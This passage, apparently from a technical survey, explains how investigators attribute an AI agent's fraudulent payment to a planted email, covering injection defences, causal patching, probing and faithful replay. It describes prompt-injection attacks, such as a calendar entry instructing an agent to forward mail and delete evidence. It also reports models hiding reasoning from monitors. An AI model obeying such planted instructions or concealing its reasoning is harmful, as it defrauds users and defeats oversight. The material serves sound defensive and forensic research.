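Behnam and Wang found that this problem affected 54 percent of the memories required for a correct answer in LongMemEval and 67 percent in LoCoMo, two sets of questions about long conversation histories. When they added or removed memories at random, the text the model read stayed the same 52 percent of the time. Their remedy reserves a few places in the context for memories picked at random with known probabilities. With this change, the score for distinguishing required and unneeded memories rose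 from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An investigator can test a suspicious note by putting it directly into the context. If she removes a note that the assistant retrieved, she should check what replaces it, because a system that retrieves a fixed number of memories will normally add the next-ranked one. If the assistant had saved the stranger's number twice, the second copy could replace the first, and she might wrongly conclude that neither copy influenced the output.

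### AgentSentry's four replays

Influence can also enter or pass through a tool result. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of the same name that tests for this while the agent is still working. Each time a tool returns a result, the system pauses the agent and prompts the model for its next action under four conditions, without carrying out any of those actions.

| Condition | User's request | Tool results |
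|---|---|---|
| orig | As given | As returned |
| mask | Replaced by a neutral probe | As returned |
| mask_sanitized | Replaced by a neutral probe | Cleaned |
| orig_sanitized | As given | Cleaned |

The probe prompts the model to summarise the material and propose a tool call if the contents suggest one. Cleaning removes instructions but keeps facts relevant to the task. In the paper's first version, each proposed action scores 2 if it would send data or change something, 1 if it would only look something up or if its wording departs from the user's goal, and 0 otherwise.

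The first version gave three differences between the average scores names from causal analysis:

- Average causal effect: ACE = orig − mask
- Indirect effect: IE = mask − mask_sanitized
- Direct effect: DE = orig_sanitized − mask_sanitized

It also stated that ACE = DE + IE, apart from sampling error, but this is not true in general. If an injection has taken over completely, so that the agent scores 2 with the original tool results and 0 with the cleaned ones, whatever the request, then ACE and DE are 0 and IE is 2. However, ACE + IE always equals orig − mask_sanitized. The system reports the error in its equation, but in this example the error is as large as the effect the equation is meant to explain.

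The names are also misleading because an indirect effect of the user's request would run from the request, through the tool results, to the action. AgentSentry replays the tool results from a cache, so changing the request cannot alter them. The request and the tool results are therefore two separate causes in a two-by-two experiment. The first version uses "indirect effect" for the effect of leaving the tool results unsanitized when a probe replaces the model's task. This shows what the text could make the model do. To learn whether the text changed the action the agent was about to take, an investigator needs orig − orig_sanitized, which the first version treats as optional.

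A later version compares the proposed tool calls themselves and makes this last contrast part of its main alarm. In one of its examples, a user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. After the first two tool results, the probe drew out the planted task, but the agent's actual next steps were to look up a contact and create the event. The system allowed both because the agent still proposed them after cleaning. After the third result, the agent proposed reading the unread email. The system blocked that call because the agent no longer proposed it once the calendar entry was cleaned.

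AgentSentry works well as a defence. In the later version's tests on AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of three agent models, and the system intervened in 2 to 5 percent of tasks without an attack. On a separate set of longer tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

AgentSentry's known failures are relevant to the invoice case. Only two of the attacks tailored to defeat it succeeded, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Cleaning keeps such facts, so the stranger's account number might remain in all four conditions and produce no difference between them. AgentSentry also trusts the agent's own earlier output. If it cleaned the email just before the payment but left the tainted note, it would repeat the mistake of deleting the email too late. It could catch the problem earlier, when the mailbox search returns, but only if the agent's next proposed step already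 looks suspicious.

### Hints that pass through written reasoning

A note can carry an email's influence without mentioning the email. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested a similar possibility with multiple-choice questions. They added a hint in favour of an answer the model had not chosen, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B, and compared the model's reasoning with and without the hint. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80 percent of their written reasoning did not acknowledge the hint, as judged by another model.

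Other researchers had taken such omissions as a sign that written reasoning does not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the reasoning still carried some of the hint's effect, by mixing hints and reasoning as in the email-and-note example. The direct effect was the change in the probability of the hinted answer when they added the hint but kept the original reasoning. The indirect effect was the change when they left out the hint but used the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. These are Pearl's natural effects, so they correspond to 0.28 and 0.68 in the earlier example and need not add up to the total effect.

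With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two sets of questions, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The balance also depended on the type of hint. The direct effect was generally larger when a line of metadata stated the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect: the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. An auditor therefore can't assume that the share of influence passing through reasoning, measured for one model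 and one kind of planted text, will hold for others.

The same study also tested a different reference condition, in which the hint stayed in place and three dots replaced all of the reasoning. In many settings, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers whose reasoning had not mentioned the hint, and in one setting with a small Llama model, 60 percent. The test corresponds to giving the assistant the email with an empty note.

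The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, so some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and those findings held. The reasoning may also have ended by stating the hinted answer, which the model could then copy, producing an indirect effect even if the earlier steps had done nothing. This possibility matters to anyone who wants to read the reasoning as an explanation, but less to the bookkeeper's company, which has to clean a note containing the stranger's number whether or not the rest of the note is sound.

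### Reasoning that the model never writes down

In all these experiments, a direct effect is one that did not pass through the text the researchers swapped. It may still have passed through many steps of computation inside the model, which are also mediators but do not appear in a log of the text.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems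 that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier had managed problems that would take at most about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. An attacker can supply such instructions, however. The EchoLeak email told Copilot never to mention the email, and a similar one could tell an assistant to leave the change of bank details out of its notes.

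The four rates in the email-and-note table remain valid when some calculation stays inside the network, because that calculation depends on the same text and random draws, but their meaning changes. Suppose a more capable assistant settles on the stranger's account without writing anything down, and pays the stranger 85 percent of the time with the email and a clean note. With the email present, the effect through the note is then only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Checking the assistant's notes would give the company almost no protection, and the investigator could not tell from the large direct effect what the model had done with the email.

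When the provider hides the model's written reasoning, the log may contain only a summary of it. The hidden text can affect both the summary and the payment, as the headache does in the drug example, but nobody outside the provider has a record of it. If the investigator inserts a clean summary and the software generates fresh hidden reasoning from the email, the assistant may pay the stranger anyway, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that reasoning played no part. She can still measure the email's total effect by removing it before the assistant reads it and counting the payments, which doesn't require seeing any of the steps in between.

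## Following paths inside the network

If an assistant chooses the stranger's account without writing anything down, the email's influence passes only through the model's internal states. An investigator who has the weights can record these states, change one and let the model continue. She can then measure direct and indirect effects much as she did with the assistant's note.

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the token's vector, so information can skip a layer. The mediator can be a token's whole vector after a given layer (its state), the output of one attention head, or a single number inside the network (a neuron).

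Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to use mediation analysis this way, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron, they recorded its value in the "man" sentence, then ran the "nurse" sentence with the neuron set to that value. To measure the direct effect, which doesn't pass through the neuron, they ran the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its "nurse" value.

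These are Pearl's natural effects, which are easier to justify here than in a drug trial. The software makes its random draw only after the network has computed the next token's probabilities, so nothing inside the network depends on chance. The investigator therefore doesn't have to decide which clean run to pair with which tainted one, a decision she did have to make with the notes.

### Activation patching

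The general procedure is now called activation patching. It requires two inputs that differ in a chosen respect. In the invoice case, the recipient could be the recorded mailbox, and the donor the same mailbox with the genuine account number in the stranger's email. The two numbers should take up equally many tokens, so that the positions line up. The investigator then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and save its states.
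2. Run it on the recipient, but at one layer and token, overwrite the state with the donor's.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers, and see how far the probability of paying the stranger has changed.

Patching a state at one layer leaves the text, the weights and every other state up to that layer as they were in the recipient run. Everything that depends on the patched state may change. The patch therefore isolates the combined effect of all routes through that state, including routes that later separate.

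Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, express the result as a recovery:

*R* = (*P*_patched − *P*_recipient) / (*P*_donor − *P*_recipient)

If the probability of the payment is 0.90 in the recipient run, 0.02 in the donor run and 0.46 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5. Patching in the opposite direction may give a different figure, for the same reason that the effect through the note was 0.60 by one calculation and 0.68 by the other.

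Patching all of the email's tokens before the first layer is the same as editing the email, so activation patching adds nothing to ordinary ablation for identifying the document responsible for the output. But it can show how far the email's information had spread by a given layer.

A full search takes a lot of compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it requires one run per component, and a model with 32 layers reading 10,000 tokens has 320,000 states. Researchers often screen the candidates with a faster approximation, then confirm the best ones with exact patches.

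### Path patching

An investigator may want to follow a single route through a state that feeds several. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised an earlier technique for doing this. Their example is a network with two blocks, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to its input:

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

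The input *x* appears four times, once for each route to the output. Path patching gives each appearance its own copy:

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Suppose *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ squares its input, and *x* is 1, so the output is 12. Changing only *x*₃ to 0 isolates the route through *f*₀ and then *f*₁. The output falls to 4, so this route has an effect of 8. An ordinary patch on *f*₀ would change both *x*₃ and *x*₁ to 0, and the output would fall to 2. The additional drop of 2 comes from the route that runs from *f*₀ straight to the output.

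In this calculation, *f*₀ is 0 on one route and 2 on another. In a medical study, this would make *f*₀ a recanting witness, but a computer can hold two copies of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

Each extra block doubles the number of routes, so researchers usually test a claim that only a few of them matter. They feed the alternative input to all the other routes and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known account of how models repeat earlier text, for example by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already appeared. In this account, one attention head records, at each token, which token came before it, and a later head uses these records to find what followed "N" last time. In a two-layer model, the routes in this account explained only 28 percent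 of the later heads' effect, and adding more routes raised this to 49 percent.

Patching experiments also need controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cases where a suggested answer in the prompt had led a model to change its own answer. Patching three heads that attended to the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. When a group of later heads was frozen, patching the random heads reversed only 3, so most of their effect had passed through that group.

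*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) applies a similar method to retrieved documents. It patches a state while holding either the attention or the MLP outputs at their unpatched values, to separate the effects that pass through each. The model tested copied a false answer when the document looked relevant to the question. Given a sentence saying that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634, it named Milan as Sweden's capital with a probability of 0.95. When the sentence left out Sweden, the model answered Stockholm.

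### Cutting attention links

Attention knockout needs no donor run. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity in all heads of several neighbouring layers, which made the attention weight zero. With prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the final token's attention to the company's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

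The text and all other links stay in place, so the cut isolates the information that passes directly from the name to the final token in those layers. But the remaining attention weights must still add up to 1, so they grow. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, cutting the first link raises the other two to 0.5 each. Some of the measured change may come from this extra attention to the other tokens.

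The more serious problem is that later tokens may already have copied the information. Suppose that at layer 5, the token marking the end of the search results attends to the stranger's account number and copies it into its own state. At layer 20, the final token attends to this marker, and the model begins to write the stranger's account number. If the investigator cuts every link from the final token to the email, the payment rate might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, and she might wrongly conclude that the email didn't cause the payment. If she cuts the links from all later tokens to the email, the marker never receives the number, and the rate might fall to 0.02.

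Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found this kind of relay in models that judge whether a request about a picture is safe. Their paired requests differed in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. The verdict was carried by the changed word in early layers, by the text after it in middle layers, and by the final token only in later layers. The final token received the verdict mainly from the text in between, so cutting only the final token's links to the changed word would probably miss most of that word's influence.

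*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a case in which such a cut failed to reveal the question's influence on the answer. When the question came before an image, cutting the answer's links to the question had no measurable effect on accuracy, although the model could hardly have answered without the question.

A link can also carry information that other information outweighs. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name 67 percent of the time. Cutting the links to the names in four middle layers reduced this to 16 percent, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90 percent. A version trained with scrambled names followed the name only 11 percent of the time. But when the researchers cut its links to the descriptions,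 it went back to following the names in more than half of cases. The route from the names was still there but had little influence while the route from the descriptions was intact.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one component or route at a time, while an attribution graph maps many at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced this kind of graph in 2025. Researchers first train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using a large number of features, few of which are active at any moment. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "bank details". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the graph's nodes as the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The link from *s* to *t* has the weight

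*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*ₛ is the source's activity and *w* is the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 1.2.

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80 percent of the effect on the output and the links that account for 95 percent. People have usually grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates much of this work, though the test covered only one model and a limited set of tasks.

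For an audit, the main weakness is that the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. The replacement also fixes the attention weights at their values from the recorded run, so an investigator could follow what the model did with the account number after attending to it, but not why it attended to the stranger's email rather than the genuine invoice. She would have to confirm any path she found by patching the real model.

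*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the term "attribution graph" differently, for a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the output. Any ordinary attribution method can supply the link weights, which are never negative and add up to 1 for the links into each output token. If 0.2 of the payment call's score comes from the email and 0.6 from the note, and 0.7 of the note's score comes from the email, the email's total is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. This total includes what the email contributed through the note. It is a share of scores, though, and doesn't predict what would happen without the email. Because the weights are never negative, a warning that made the payment less likely could not get a negative score.

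### Reading an instruction and acting on it

Researchers have used these tools to look for the layers where a model's states begin to determine whether it obeys a prompt injection. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the role of a customer service agent and then tried to make them abandon it. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could detect an attack from the states at each of the 36 layers with at least 80 percent accuracy. In runs where the model obeyed the attack, the researchers then replaced the final token's state with the average from runs where it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped about nine in ten attacks. Across the models tested in this setting, the replacement stopped 77 to 92 percent of attacks when made at the most effective layer.

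*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked at indirect injection and a narrower signal, whether the model's states distinguish an instruction from data. The words "Calculate 24 plus 76" are an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". The researchers wrote 1,440 such prompts, with and without quotation marks, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the state at the last token before the model acts.

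The strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of data, so random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only length, punctuation and similar features reached 0.508.

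Yu and colleagues then tested whether changing this signal changes what the model does. They subtracted the average state for data from the average state for instructions to get a "role direction". They took 100 pairs of requests, each with one request that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator, and patched Qwen's state from one request into the other. One patch replaced the whole state, another replaced only the part along the role direction, and a third replaced everything else.

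| Layer (of 28) | Tool choices flipped, whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the role is readable in earlier layers than those where changing it affects the choice of tool. But up to layer 16, even swapping the whole state never changed the tool, probably because the choice of tool had not yet reached the final token. The table's zeros for the role direction in those layers are therefore little evidence about role itself. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so their roles were the same. If swapping the part along the role direction turns a weather request into a calculation, that direction probably also carries information about the tool by layer 18. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures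 sensitivity to an edit and does not establish how an unedited model uses the direction.

Their tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, are closer to a real incident. From training runs, they computed the average difference between agents that obeyed an injection and agents that resisted, and then reduced this component in new runs. The position of the edit mattered a great deal:

| Where the edit was made | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama |
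|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84% | 83% |
| Last token before the action | 31% | 33% |
| The injected text | 28% | 30% |
| A random token | 83% | 82% |

The random-token control shows that the edit did not work just by disturbing the model. The probe was most accurate at the last token before the action, but the edit worked slightly better on the injected text, so the position where a probe is most accurate may not be the best place to edit.

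An auditor can find a direction that distinguishes hijacked runs from resisted ones but has little effect on attack success when edited. At layer 20, the original role direction separated hijacked AgentDojo runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.727, but editing along it lowered attack success in the simulated Slack workspace only from 34.6 to 33.8 percent, about as much as editing along a random direction. Editing along a direction computed from Slack runs lowered the rate to 21.2 percent.

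Directions also transferred poorly between channels, the sources from which the injected text arrives. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in that channel from 85 to 15 percent but barely reduced it for Slack messages or stored memories. One learned from memories cut the success rate of memory attacks from 62 to 19 percent. The researchers could still read the role across channels, with an AUROC of 0.958 after they removed the information that identified the channel.

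A probe may show that the assistant's internal states represented the change-of-bank email as an instruction, but the same representation might appear in runs where the assistant refuses to pay. To claim that this representation caused the payment, the investigator would have to change it, see the payment stop, and find that equally large changes elsewhere do not stop the payment.

### Assumptions an audit must defend

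All of these methods require the model's weights, which the developer usually keeps private. They also assume that a patched state resembles one the model could reach by itself. An average over many runs may match no actual run, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that patches can activate routes that are dormant in normal use. When Wen and colleagues placed attacks in retrieved text, patching in the average state from runs that had resisted stopped 43 percent of the attacks, but so did patching in a random vector of the same size.

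The choice of donor needs to be justified, as the reference condition does in ablation. In a smaller set of attacks through retrieved text, Wen and colleagues stopped 95 percent with a donor built from direct attacks, but only 7 to 16 percent when they used runs from the same set in which the model had resisted the attack. A low figure may therefore reflect a poor donor. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results depend on the size of the patched component and how behaviour is measured.

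Finally, the findings have to carry over from small open models to the one that made the payment. Wen and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that patching a single token had weaker effects in models that reason at length and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. No single-token patch controlled an agent's behaviour over a whole task. Yu and colleagues also found that, in AgentDojo runs that had reached at least a third step, attacks still succeeded 84 percent of the time after a single-token edit at layer 24. Repeating the edit at layers 20 and 22 brought the rate for all runs down to 27 percent. An investigator who patches one token in a long episode and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the email had no influence.

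## Re-running a recorded incident faithfully

When an investigator deletes an email, swaps a note or patches an internal state, she attributes any change in the outcome to that edit. This is justified only if everything else matches the incident. If the provider has updated the model since the payment, or the mailbox search now returns a fifth email, she can't tell which difference changed the outcome.

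### What she has to restore

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the reasons why an agent behaves differently from run to run by the part of the system where they arise. Their list translates into the invoice case as follows:

| Part of the system | What to restore | How |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model read, including tool descriptions and stored memories | Reuse the logged text and don't repeat the search |
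| Tools and external state | The mailbox, the bank's list of payees, the clock | Snapshots, recorded results or simulated tools |
| Scaffolding | The code that reads tool calls, retries them and blocks some | The same version, rules and time limits |
| Model and server | The model version, numerical precision and hardware | Fix them on a private server |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and similar settings | Reuse the logged values |
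| Random streams | The position in each sequence of random numbers | Save and restore the generator's state |

The last row matters because software rarely uses true randomness. A generator computes a fixed sequence of numbers from a seed. If two copies of a model have the same context and calculate in the same way, they give every token the same probability. If their generators are also at the same position in the same sequence, they pick the same token, so their contexts still match at the next step. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that the whole output repeats, even with sampling.

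External state is harder to restore. The investigator can't let the assistant send the money again, so she needs a simulated payment tool. Recorded tool results help only while the new run makes the same calls as the original. Without the change-of-bank email, the assistant might open a supplier directory that it didn't open in the original run, and the log would contain no result for that call. AgentSentry largely avoids this problem because it samples only the agent's next action.

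External state can also carry the email's influence. Suppose the assistant saved the stranger as a payee at the bank before making the payment. If the investigator removes the email from the text but leaves the payee in place, the re-run starts from a situation that could hardly have arisen without the email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, advise restarting from before the event in such cases, or changing the text and the external state together.

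### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

In an exact replay, the new run reproduces the recorded one token for token and call for call. Agreement in distribution is a weaker requirement, which the restored system meets if, over many runs, it produces each outcome as often as the original would have.

The investigator's re-runs need only match the original system's output distribution to support the claim that removing the email cuts the chance of a payment to the stranger from 0.90 to 0.02, so she can use fresh random numbers in every run. She needs exact replay if she wants to claim that this particular payment would not have happened without the email, with chance playing out as it did that day. For that claim, she also needs to know how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

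Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should publish a replay certificate. This is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nothing has been edited in either. For claims about rates, the certificate would show that the restored and reference systems' rates agree within a margin fixed in advance. An experiment they planned but did not carry out would have needed about 1,500 independent pairs for a margin of five percentage points.

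An incident also happens only once, so the investigator has no original rate to compare with. If she knows the seed, she could use a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) to check that she has restored the right model. The method is to run a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compare its choices with the recorded tokens. Rounding differences cause a few mismatches, while a different model or a bug causes more. With 300 tokens of output, this method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each.

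### Identical snapshots that ran differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether restoring a saved state gives exact replay. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment whose tools can fail at random, and picked 24 states partway through its tasks. A fixed script that knew the right answers, rather than a language model, made the tool calls and retried those that failed.

The researchers compared snapshots by their hashes, short fingerprints computed from the saved data. This method detected all 45 single changes they deliberately made to the data. They then restored each snapshot in a new process that started with the same seed as the live run, and compared what followed.

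| How the run continued | States that differed from the live run, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run repeated with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded steps repeated to rebuild the state | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot and random-stream position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Five copies of each snapshot, restored with the same seed, agreed with one another in all 24 states. However, the snapshots did not record how many random numbers the live run had already used. If the live run had used twelve before the snapshot, it continued with the thirteenth, while every copy started again from the first. As a result, the copies differed from the live run about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have (an expected 45 and 84 percent of states). An investigator who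 compared the copies only with each other would have approved every snapshot.

Saving and restoring the position in the random stream removed every difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that this does not prove that the snapshot is complete. It could still lack something that only an altered run would use, such as the supplier directory. When they restored the database files in a second environment, AppWorld, the program kept using copies in memory instead and gave no error message.

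The final grade never differed in any condition, because the script kept retrying until its calls succeeded. Comparing only outcomes would have made the replays look perfectly faithful. An assistant whose mailbox search failed might instead try other words and never retrieve the stranger's email, but the experiment did not measure such effects. The experiment shows that matching hashes don't guarantee a faithful replay. How often an unfaithful replay leads to a wrong attribution is still unknown.

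According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier methods they reviewed reports a measured certificate. For one of these methods, CausalFlow, Bonagiri and colleagues re-executed the altered steps only on programming tasks and predicted the outcome on the other three sets, so 354 of their 555 repairs rest on predictions.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool that changes one step of a recorded run and lets the agent decide everything after it afresh. The user can redraw the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or swap the model. To find the step responsible for a bad outcome, the tool works as follows:

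1. Keep all steps before step *k* as recorded.
2. Redraw step *k* from the same model with the same context, and let the run continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times, and compare the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded run.
4. Do the same for every step, and name the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

The last rule is needed because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah calls the step this rule selects the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could still rescue the run. In a demonstration, a customer-support agent reads a planted instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey and then issues the refund. The tool selects the decision rather than the refund call that followed.

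The invoice case shows a limit of this procedure. In the version with one email, the assistant always writes a tainted note and then pays the stranger 90 percent of the time. If the investigator redraws either the note or the payment call, the payment rate is 0.90, compared with 1 in the recorded run. With enough runs, she could distinguish both effects of 0.10 from zero, and under the rule she would identify the payment call because it comes later. Redrawing steps can't expose the email, which stays in the context throughout. To expose it, she would have to use the tool's option to replace the search result, which would lower the rate to 0.02.

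Shah validated the tool only on small synthetic models with known answers. In one, the tool correctly identified the middle of three steps as the one that decided the outcome. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The tool's estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. The three estimates added up to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

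That total implies that each of the two steps went wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so its effect is 0.91. Redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total, which is why Shah also provides Shapley values.

These tests confirm that the tool's arithmetic is correct, but not that it can restore a real agent. Shah's tool reports an action-match rate, which is how often a replay picks the recorded action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah's paper gives no figure for this rate. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects.

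### Reusing the same random draws

Shah leaves for later work the idea of giving the recorded and altered runs the same random draws. The Gumbel-max construction is one way to do this. For each possible token *t*, the software draws a random number *u*ₜ from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many values. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ,

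where *p*ₜ is the token's probability. This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the generator's state at every token. They can then alter the text, let the model compute new probabilities, and combine these with the original random numbers. Reusing only the seed would not work when they restart in the middle of an output, because the generator would begin again from its first number, as it did in the restored snapshots.

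In their example, token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the software picks A. If a change in the text raises A's probability to 0.7, the software is certain to pick A again when it reuses the same random numbers. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call this property counterfactual stability. The choice can switch only to an option whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice.

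Output probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened in one incident. Suppose an assistant's decision comes down to a single token. With the email, it pays the stranger half the time and otherwise asks the bookkeeper a question. Without the email, it pays the stranger half the time and otherwise pays the printing supplier. In the recorded run, the email was present and the assistant paid the stranger. The answer to whether it would have done so anyway depends on the sampling software:

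| How the software picks a token | Chance that it would have paid the stranger without the email |
|---|---|
| One random number from 0 to 1, options in the order stranger, question, supplier | 1 |
| One random number from 0 to 1, options in the order question, stranger, supplier | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 2/3 |

With the first order, the stranger has the lower half of the range with or without the email. With the second, the stranger has the upper half with the email and the lower half without it, so no random number selects the stranger in both cases. Under Gumbel-max, we know that the stranger's random number was larger than the question's, and the chance that it is also larger than the supplier's is two in three.

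All three programs would produce the same rates in any number of runs, so the investigator could not tell them apart by experiment. The bounds on the probability of necessity reflect the same ambiguity. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two options, which removes the ambiguity.

An investigator can defend the Gumbel-max answer if the assistant's software worked that way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works this way. If nobody saved the random numbers, she can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024), which draws sets of numbers that would have produced the recorded text, and get a range of possible outcomes. Ravfogel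 and colleagues justify the Gumbel model mainly by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choices, which is weak support for a claim about a particular company's server.

Shared draws can also mislead when the same token means something different in the re-run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the draws makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. The same could happen if the assistant picked an account from a numbered list and removing an email renumbered the list. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious, but an auditor would then have to defend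 the choice of categories.

### How many runs a rate needs

Claims about rates avoid these difficulties but can require many runs. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual planning formula for the number of runs in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which is the chance that the test finds a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance that it detects a real difference of the stated size.

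| Comparison | Rates | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only fraudulent email after the assistant has written its note | 0.90 and 0.70 | 59 |
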